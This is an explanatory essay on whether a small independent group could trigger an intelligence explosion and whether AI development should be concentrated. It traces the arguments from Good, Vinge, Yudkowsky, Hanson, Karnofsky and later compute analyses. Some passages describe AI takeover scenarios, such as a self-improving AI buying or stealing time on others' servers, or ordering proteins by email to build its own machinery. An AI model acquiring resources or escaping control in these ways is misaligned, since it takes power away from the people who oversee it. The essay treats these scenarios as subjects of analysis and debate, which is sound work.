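# Could a small independent group start an intelligence explosion, and should AI development therefore be concentrated in a few careful hands?

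## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that their capability quickly rises far above the human level. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and later writers often called it the Singularity. Several of them expected a small project to set it off. The essay *Tracing the steps* recounts a 2011 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson asked whether "some small nucleus" would end up with all the resources or a whole civilisation would take part.

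Since then, AI has become an industry that runs on large computers. The most capable models come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, using whole data centres of chips. But methods spread, prices fall, and AI systems have begun to do research that once needed a staff. So it is still an open question whether a small group outside those companies could start an intelligence explosion. The answer matters for policy because fear of such a group is one reason people have given for concentrated development, in which one or very few projects build the most capable AI while everyone else stays behind, willingly or not.

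### The intelligence explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's argument that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would then design even better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three ways the loop can run: through better code and designs, through better training data, and through many AI agents that divide the work among them.

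Recursive self-improvement doesn't have to lead to an explosion. Ord uses the term even for cases where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. Something of the kind is already under way at the large companies. In November 2026, Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reported that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of research at the developer Anthropic. Two months earlier, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) had judged that such gains were still too small to set off an explosion, though probably getting close to that level.

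Growth in the research workforce would carry the loop over that level. As AI systems improve at research, they act as a larger and faster workforce, which builds systems that enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues list four frictions. Good ideas get harder to find. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps are slow however many researchers there are, such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

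They use a formula to weigh the growing workforce against the increasing difficulty of the problems. If A is the quality of AI software, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. With their central values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) and a first doubling of A in 4.5 months, the next doubling takes about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The values are based on historical data from three subfields of AI, and for two of them the margin of error includes cases where progress slows instead. The example also leaves out the other frictions.

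Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that such a curve is possible only if the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to go that far. In the looser sense needed for the debate over small groups, the Singularity is the intelligence explosion, and a Singularity breakthrough is the technical advance that would start it.

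Asking who could start an intelligence explosion assumes, for the sake of argument, that somebody could, but not everyone expects one to happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier developers.

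### How developers build a model

A modern language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a short piece of text, across an enormous body of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as often the stage that takes the most computation and data. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for correct solutions to programming problems. Developers increasingly look for gains at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Running the model is called inference, and each answer also takes some computation.

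A hobbyist can run the whole sequence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published nanochat, a program of around 8,000 lines that pretrains a small model, fine-tunes it and serves it on a chat page. When it came out, Willison (2025) reported that running it for four hours on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips cost about $100 and produced a model that could hold a conversation, though not quite a coherent one.

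Different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A small group can therefore avoid the most expensive stage by taking a model that someone else has pretrained and working on the rest.

### Compute and better methods

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI. They count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) or in chip-hours. As a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to correct it.

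The chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence, for example, trained Ripple-65B Preview, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens, according to its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The rule gives 6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion, or about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the training would take about 3.3 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, the rate nanochat's users paid, it would cost roughly $10 million. That estimate covers only one pretraining run and excludes failed runs, experiments, post-training and salaries.

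Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same performance for less compute, or more performance for the same compute. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, for about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's test score in about three hours on eight H100s for $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduced. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24. Better methods account for only part of these reductions, because an H100 is much faster than the 2019 chips and rental prices also changed.

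Estimates differ on how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, put the fall at roughly threefold a year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of a halving every 4.5 months, which is about sixfold a year.

Such progress makes a given capability cheaper for everyone (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy more capability (the performance effect). If a published method makes training three times as efficient, a group with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $3 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that used to cost $3 billion. The small group is closer to last year's frontier, but not to this year's, because the company has advanced by the same factor.

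### Open weights and distillation

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. In October 2026 the start-up Recursive published the weights of Flint, a programming model with 40 billion parameters. Journalists ran it on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory, according to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026). Anyone who downloads Flint gets the result of its pretraining without paying for that pretraining.

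Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Recursive did this with Flint. It compressed the model to fit on a laptop, which made it less accurate, and then trained the compressed version on the fuller version's outputs. By the company's own tests, the small version ended up only 0.7 points behind. Recursive owned both models, but a rival can also collect a model's answers and train on them. One researcher told Field and colleagues that companies would keep their largest models to themselves partly because a release "risks distillation".

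Both routes shorten lead time, the interval between the first developer's reaching a capability and others' reaching it.

### Four questions in one

"Could a small group do it?" combines four questions. Could a small group discover the key idea? Could it be the first to build a working system from that idea? Could it reproduce the system soon after a leader had built it? And could it use the system to start a process of self-improvement that reaches far beyond human capability?

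In one possible scenario, five university researchers find a training method that lets a model complete long research projects with few mistakes. They demonstrate it on a small model, using a few dozen rented chips, and publish. A frontier developer reads the paper, adds its own data and data centres, and four months later has the first system that does AI research as well as its staff. Within another year, a company of thirty people uses an open-weight model and distillation to build a system about as good as that first one. The company runs a couple of hundred copies, while the frontier developer runs millions. By the time the company's copies have produced one better successor, the developer is several generations further on.

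In this story, one small group discovered the idea and another reproduced the system, but neither group built it first or started an intelligence explosion. If the few dozen chips had been enough for the full system, the five researchers who discovered the idea would also have built the first system, and possibly started an intelligence explosion, before anyone else had read about it.

The gap between hundreds of copies and millions is realistic. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that AI models use about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI reaches expert level, if running it takes as much compute as it does today. A group with a hundred-thousandth of that compute could run 200, which is fewer than the number of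 human researchers a frontier company employs now.

In Ord's formula, AI labour equals compute times software efficiency. A group with a thousandth of a leader's compute therefore matches the leader's AI labour only if its software is a thousand times as efficient as the leader's, and only until the leader has the same software. Even while it matched the leader, the group would have fewer chips for experiments, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on how much that matters mixed. Much of the disagreement about small groups is about whether any new method could make software that much more efficient.

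Ord points out that recursive self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. At ten times today's pace, a three-month delay equals two and a half years of progress at the present rate. A rival that repeats the leader's result after a delay that would be short today might then be too late to affect the race, although its copy could still do harm in careless hands.

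### Small in what?

A small group can be one with few people, little money, or little compute, or one that doesn't depend on a large company. Writers on the subject often mean one of these but give evidence for another.

A team of ten that rents 10,000 H100s for a hundred days at $3 per chip-hour spends $72 million and gets about seven times the compute of the Ripple run above. This team is small only in headcount. It is also not independent, because the owner of the chips knows about the order and can end the contract. A team of ten inside a frontier developer is also small only in headcount, and we can learn little about outsiders from what it achieves.

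Recursive, the maker of Flint, is a real example of a group that is small in people but not in money. It had roughly 20 people when it raised at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. The round eventually reached $650 million, and The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* lists Google's venture arm, Nvidia and AMD's venture arm among the investors. A hobbyist running nanochat, by contrast, is small in people, money and compute, but still rents chips from somebody and gets a model of 2019 quality.

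A group can be more or less independent. It may rely on large companies for capital, chips, open weights or paid access to their models, and each of these gives someone a chance to notice or stop the group. The hardest case for policy is the small unaffiliated group, meaning a team of at most a few dozen people that is not part of a leading developer and has no frontier-scale compute of its own.

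### From "a small group could win" to what should be done

If a small independent group could start an intelligence explosion before anyone else could respond, safety work at the large developers would not be enough, because even excellent safeguards there would not constrain an unmonitored team elsewhere. Most current proposals focus on the companies. Chan and colleagues want reporting and auditing to be strictest for firms at the frontier of automated research or above some capability threshold. Such a threshold would in principle cover a small group, but a regulator could apply it only if it knew the group existed. They also propose closer oversight of data centres, which would detect a team renting 10,000 chips but not one that needs only forty.

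People have drawn quite different conclusions from the same premise. One is that a careful group must win first, and between 2012 and 2018 several authors worked out formal arguments for having few competitors. That conclusion needs more than the premise. The careful group must also be identifiable in advance, keep its method from leaking, and use its lead before the others catch up. Believing the premise has a drawback too, because people who think that any small team might win without warning have a reason to hurry, however much they care about safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes a milder position. It recommends making it more likely that those with the most power over advanced AI are responsible and accountable, and it also recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties.

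Another conclusion is that everyone should be restricted. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. This is a strong form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The less compute a dangerous project needs, the further the restrictions would have to reach, because a few dozen chips are easier to hide than a large cluster. Restrictions can also end up concentrating development. Chan and colleagues warn that badly drafted powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

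Another response is to conclude that nobody can reliably prevent the event, and to prepare society for it with emergency plans, defences against misuse and institutions that can decide faster. The advantage is that nobody needs to know who will be first, but defences can take longer to deploy than threats take to spread. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and inject them one patient at a time.

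If no small group could win, the argument for a careful project that gets there before the amateurs would lose its force. But the large developers could still race one another, and a single winner among them would hold enormous power. Concentration of power was among the most common worries in Field and colleagues' interviews. If a small group could only discover the idea, there would still be a policy question about what researchers publish. If it could only repeat the system, there would be one about how a leader uses a temporary lead.

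## 1965–2013: The expectation that a small project would win

Good's 1965 argument does not depend on who builds the first "ultraintelligent machine". Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints the central passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many people have since questioned the intelligence explosion Good called unquestionable.

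Good started from a machine that already outdoes every human at every intellectual task. This left open how weak a machine could be and still start an intelligence explosion, and how many people it would take to build one. Over the next four decades, several writers came to think that a fairly weak program would be enough and that a handful of people could write it.

In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that the work would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This argument is far stronger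 for someone who already believes that a small group could succeed, because a ban has to cover more people when the work takes less equipment.

### A program that rewrites itself

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. At first Yudkowsky wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a greater intelligence would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had given up that assumption, and the Institute turned to the problem of giving such an AI good goals that it would keep. He called an AI with such goals "Friendly", and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he had already tried to describe the architecture it would need.

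The Institute hoped to get there by building a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to improve it. The programmers would only have to make it good enough at designing AI to take over from them, not equal to a human mind. It would then get the rest of the way through recursive self-improvement.

Building a self-improving AI looked like work for a few brilliant people with modest equipment. If a program finds ten rewrites that each double its speed, it becomes about a thousand times as fast on the same hardware. A team that relied on hardware for that speedup would have to buy about a thousand computers. The AI could also get more hardware later. In one scenario Yudkowsky describes, it buys or steals time on other people's servers once it is clever enough.

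Biology seemed to support the same view. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large, yet humans have achieved far more. Yudkowsky concluded that software probably matters more than hardware. Vinge had made a related point about speed, doubting that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

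The idea assumed that a program could be skilled at designing AI while knowing little else. Nobody had built such a program. Language models later learned to program in nearly the opposite way, after their developers trained them on an enormous range of human writing, including code.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2008) drew out the strategic consequences in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

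He used the first nuclear reactor to explain why a field famous for slow progress might suddenly produce something very fast. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The important number is k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Each added layer of bricks raised k a little by giving neutrons more chances to hit uranium before they escaped.

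Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team added the 57th with the control rods in place. These were wooden strips covered in cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons. The next day they drew the last rod out in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep rising, and it did.

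The small change in k mattered because it took k past 1. While k is below 1, each fission leads to a total of 1/(1−k) fissions, counting itself, before the chain dies out. At k = 0.9994 the total is about 1,700. At k = 1.0006 there is no such limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky's point was that the physicists had added material steadily, and the pile's behaviour still changed when k passed 1. In the same way, AI could improve gradually through human work for years, until one self-improvement led on average to slightly more than one further improvement.

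Yudkowsky's second lesson was about speed. Fermi's pile took years of human work to build, but once it ran, the reaction followed the timescale of neutrons. Yudkowsky later added that with the neutron multiplication factor k at 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, which is about 14 doublings, or a factor of 16,000. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, growing roughly a thousandfold every second. Fermi knew about the delay and used it. Yudkowsky worried that AI researchers had no comparable theory and would, in effect, change their systems just to see what happened.

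If AI behaves like this, a small project could get an enormous lead without warning. Two competitors might look almost equal when one is just below the threshold and the other just above it. But the comparison gives no reason to expect the project above the threshold to be small. Fermi's pile contained hundreds of tonnes of graphite and tens of tonnes of uranium, which the United States government paid for during the war. A threshold favours small groups only if reaching it takes a better design rather than more material. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he meant the pile as a simple first illustration, not as an argument by analogy. He has continued to use it, however, including in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

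### Cheaper hardware and the skill it replaces

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated computing power as a substitute for understanding, and he did not think large computers were the main thing AI needed. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding, by trying out variations on a vast scale for a very long time. A researcher with a deep theory of intelligence might need only a modest computer, and one with a poor theory might still succeed by brute force if computers became cheap enough.

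Computing was quickly becoming cheaper. If its price halves every 18 months, as people often assumed at the time, it falls about a hundredfold in ten years, so a project that needs $100 million of computing would need only $1 million a decade later. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

He argued that cheap computing does much less for safety. It helps people get a program to work without knowing why it works, and those people are the least able to say what goals it has. He considered it tolerable if nobody managed to build AI, or if someone built it and made it Friendly, but falling prices made it easier to build AI without making it Friendly. Anyone who accepted this argument would see delay as dangerous, because each year more people would be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe.

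This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small winner. Falling prices help rich developers as much as poor ones, through the performance effect. If brute force can replace insight, the party with the most computing power should get there first, and an amateur with $1 million arrives ten years after somebody could have done it with $100 million. A small group wins only if better-funded parties aren't trying or are trying the wrong thing. In 2008 this was a reasonable expectation, since hardly anyone with large sums to spend was aiming at general AI.

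### Everyone, a majority or one group

The chapter then sorts safety strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as the voters of a country or the members of the United Nations, but still works if a few don't cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task.

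Yudkowsky considered strategies that need everyone's cooperation hopeless. He thought strategies that need most people's cooperation could work, but would take decades and a good deal of luck. He preferred a strategy that a small group could carry out, wherever one was available, because raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing global politics.

Whether one is available depends on what AI turns out to be like. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage, and many Friendly AIs can hold a few hostile ones in check, it's enough for most developers to be careful. They can learn from each other's successes, and a law could make them report their safety methods or penalise them for damage. But the first AI to pass some threshold might be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or prevent any hostile successor if it is Friendly. In that case, the outcome depends on that first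 AI. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect and gave the human species as an example. People got to speech and technology slightly earlier than chimpanzees, their close relatives, and ended up with all the power.

There is also a hopeless case, in which one hostile AI can destroy humanity and no Friendly AI can stop people from building AIs one after another. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up. He used the same comparison to argue against a proposal to build only AIs with a fixed limit on their abilities. Unless the limited AIs could defeat unlimited ones or prevent people from building them, people would keep building unlimited AIs until one was hostile.

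Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence likely, so he planned for a case in which the first mover had to get Friendliness right on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He admitted that he couldn't calculate the probability of a jump, but argued that preparing for one was much safer than assuming slow growth. If no jump came, the technical work would still help a majority of developers to build Friendly AIs, whereas a jump would be fatal if everyone had prepared for slow growth.

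This, together with Vinge's claim and the falling price of computing, gave the Institute its plan. It believed that nobody could stop the technology, that the first system would decide the outcome, and that careless people could build one more easily each year. A careful group should therefore work out how to make an AI Friendly and then, if possible, build the first one itself. Some sympathisers imagined a milder version, in which the Institute would publish a theory of Friendliness for whoever built the first system. The weakness of that version is that a builder working in secret and in a hurry has little reason to stop and apply somebody else's theory.

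The plan is demanding because the group has to be both careful and first. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argued against it as early as 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) told readers who defended the plan that a small team aiming for speed and secrecy can't trust its own checking. He pointed to cryptographic systems whose designers had published proofs of security. The whole research community could examine those proofs and had strong reasons to look for mistakes, yet some of the systems turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had rested on a false assumption. A secret AI project would face a harder problem with far fewer reviewers. Dai also asked by what process such a group could legitimately decide for everyone else, and considered it lucky that the Institute's designs had never come close to working.

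One reader replied that the group could try to solve the problem, use the solution if it found one, and otherwise launch nothing. Cryptographers do sometimes know that a system is secure against a certain class of attacks. Another reader thought that a large international project would have the same problems as a small private one, including untested philosophy and a few people with world-altering power. These replies answer the charge that the plan was bound to fail, but not the worry that haste would push the group to launch with a solution it did not fully trust. The Institute eventually abandoned the plan and, in the 2020s, came to favour an international halt.

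### Hanson's question about tools

Hanson made the most sustained challenge to the first-mover idea. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it for several weeks on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for the sudden rise of a self-improving AI.

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could change the world quickly. In earlier work he had estimated that the world economy, which now takes many years to double, might double every few months or even every month. But he doubted that one project would get far ahead of everyone else while this happened.

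Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and continue improving the tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history have been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

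His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who came close to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people make better computer tools. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. He never claimed that he would take over the world, but he had the right vision, a large head start and a loop of self-improvement. Yet his team didn't become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

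Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that no small team can supply them all. He therefore did not think that Engelbart had missed some crucial insight, and he suspected that a glimpse of modern software would not have helped him much. Likewise, he thought that most of an AI's capability would lie in its accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, and very little in one brilliant design.

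He then listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap grows when earlier wins help a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpy design"). It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need parts from each other, because then a supplier gains from its customer's success. Early life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more. He expected it to leak even more in the next transition.

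His other argument was about trade. A project that makes everything itself gives up the work of everyone outside it, while rivals that buy and sell improvements draw on the whole economy. Ten people make up about one 700-millionth of a world population of seven billion. If output per person starts out equal, the ten must double their output about 29 more times than everyone else does to match the rest of humanity. Meanwhile, the others could copy them, hire from them and sell to one another.

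### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but added one he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved itself would change the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the factor and didn't see why AIs should have a larger cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

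In an earlier exchange on the same point, Hanson had observed that average IQ scores rose over the twentieth century and computers made engineers much more capable, yet progress in chips did not accelerate. Design problems had become harder as the engineers became smarter. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence stays roughly constant in all these examples and nothing feeds back into it, so it is not surprising that progress levels off.

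He also had an answer to the argument about trade. Companies can buy each other's machines because people have designed the machines to fit together, but two AI projects may organise knowledge in completely different ways. An improvement to how one system represents the world may be useless to another, much as a chimpanzee could not use part of a human brain. At the time, AI researchers rarely plugged one another's code into their own programs; they read the paper and wrote their own version. If a few deep insights matter most, and the systems built on them cannot swap parts, then the project with the insights loses little by working alone.

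Hanson replied that this might only be because the field was young. New technologies often begin in many incompatible forms and settle on shared standards later, and AI systems that could share would then have an advantage over those that could not. The difficulty of transferring parts also protects a leader less than it seems to, because a rival that learns the leader's basic design can drop its own system and rebuild the leader's. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depended on both leaks of ideas and trade in parts being slow.

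### The basement

In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in New York. *Tracing the steps* quotes Yudkowsky describing the fastest kind of intelligence explosion as an AI that rewrites its own source code, and using the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, the system starts very small, improves, and outcompetes the rest of the world. Hanson replied that language, farming and industry each vastly increased growth, but that the places that industrialised first gained only a moderate advantage. He also insisted that "content is what matters", meaning what a mind knows rather than how it is built.

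After the debate, Hanson reduced the dispute to a question about architecture. Suppose there were twenty deep insights into the design of minds, each of which made a system twice as effective and so just able to find the next. Together they would improve the system about a millionfold (2^20), which he thought was still nowhere near enough for a basement project to overtake the world. He saw no sign of such a dense run of discoveries in AI research, only endless variations on a few old designs, in systems that had far too little content.

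Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore made different forecasts, Hanson from the history of economies, using the spread of farming and industry, and Yudkowsky from the history of brains, using the split between people and chimpanzees. Neither history could settle the matter, because an AI project resembles a firm in some ways and a species in others. But the two views imply different things about the years before an intelligence explosion.

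If Hanson was right, AI should become useful in many places at once, and better systems should come from more data, more specialised parts and more money. The leaders should be only slightly ahead, and their rivals should copy them quickly, buy from the same suppliers and settle on common designs. The world economy should start growing faster before any one project becomes powerful enough to dominate it.

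If Yudkowsky was right, AI might look unimpressive until quite late, and total spending should be a poor guide to who is ahead. Progress should come mainly from rare insights. Competing projects should be unable to use each other's improvements, and one should eventually leave the others behind within months or less, perhaps without outsiders noticing. His view is harder to test in advance, since a long period of gradual progress could still end in a jump. But it also implies that a small team with a better design should often beat a large one with more computers during the gradual period, which can be tested.

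### Karnofsky's criticism

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined the Institute's plan in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" and explained why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. He took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and his criticism was mostly of the claim that the Institute would reduce them.

Karnofsky first objected to the goal itself. If the Institute's researchers did produce a theory of Friendliness and convinced themselves that it was right, they would then switch on an AI that nobody could stop, based on reasoning that nobody had been able to test. He thought a mistake was very likely, however able the team, and that an AI designed to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal with all its power would therefore be extremely dangerous.

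He proposed "tool AI" as an alternative. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A very capable AI could likewise answer questions and show its reasoning without acting on its own. If developers could build such tools first, people could use them to study the dangers of more independent systems, and there would be much less reason to race to launch the first agent.

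Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario needed too many things to be true together. For example, if it required five independent conditions, each with a probability of 70 per cent, the chance that all five held would be about 17 per cent. His remaining doubts were about the organisation, which had few endorsements from recognised experts, few achievements, and little work whose success outsiders could check. The lack of checkable work matters for any group that wants others to trust it with a decisive lead, because donors and governments can judge a group only by what they can see, and the plan called for much secrecy.

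Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, accepted many of the criticisms and described what it was doing to improve. Yudkowsky answered the proposal about tools. He wrote that people can rely on a route planner because they know what makes a route good and can inspect the result. But a plan to cure a disease or redesign an economy might be too complicated for anyone to check, and its consequences would depend on how people reacted to the advice. A program that searches for the most effective plan can then do harm even if a person carries it out. Making such a tool safe would require much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

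That is a good reply to the claim that tools are automatically safe, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's first objection. If nobody can check a complicated plan by looking at it, it is hard to see how a small team could check its own design for a mind that makes such plans. The reply also doesn't show that the Institute, or any other small group, would be the first to build such a mind.

### Returns on thinking

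In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into a research question by asking what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking. He used k again, this time as a metaphor for that return, and compared three cases.

If k is below 1, the process dies out. This would happen to an AI whose gains are the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.9 units. When it reinvests those, it has 1,006.9 units to work with, but its next gain is still only about 6.9. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only slightly more done than one, and nobody would pay to build them.

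If k is just above 1, AI joins the economy and makes it grow faster. Any single AI is a tiny part of a world with billions of people, and most progress in AI still comes from everybody else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but added that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one system can improve itself without waiting for a new chip factory. It starts with better software and more servers. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build its own faster machinery.

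Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence don't seem to have become steeply harder to achieve. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection, which improved brains without having to understand them. A researcher, human or artificial, may find each new idea harder to reach than the last. Hanson's objection about engineers and chips reappears as β in Chan and colleagues' formula, and Yudkowsky's threshold at k = 1 corresponds roughly to λ = β.

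Large returns are not enough to make the explosion local, because the gap between projects also depends on the leader's head start. Ord points out that a head start matters more when progress is faster. With a thirteen-week lead, the leader is twice as capable as the next project if each doubles its capability every thirteen weeks, but 2^13, or about 8,000, times as capable if each doubles every week. Leaks and copying make a single winner less likely by shortening the head start. Hanson's arguments were mostly about the head start, and Yudkowsky's were mostly about the speed of progress.

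In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky listed among its questions whether an intelligence explosion would happen within one project or across the whole economy. He also described the minimum conditions for starting one as a great open uncertainty. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient but was probably far more than necessary. In 2013, neither he nor Hanson could determine how much less would be enough, or whether a group without a large computer could reach it. Some researchers still argue that starting an intelligence explosion takes ideas rather than much compute.

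## 2012–2018: The case for a few careful developers

The Institute's plan depended on one particular group being both careful and first. From about 2012, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, worked on the more general claim that the world is safer with few AI developers than with many. They formulated two arguments for it mathematically, one about rivals who knowingly skimp on safety and the other about well-meaning groups that misjudge a danger.

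### Racing and skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

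A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on precautions. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill when µ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap when µ is 10.

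Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 are racing, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has a 50 per cent chance of success. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and its AI works in 90 per cent of those wins, which raises its chance of success to about 54 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach s = 0.5, where the added risk of an accident from a further cut would cancel out the gain in wins. This is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team's chance of success is 25 per cent, half what it would be if both had chosen complete safety.

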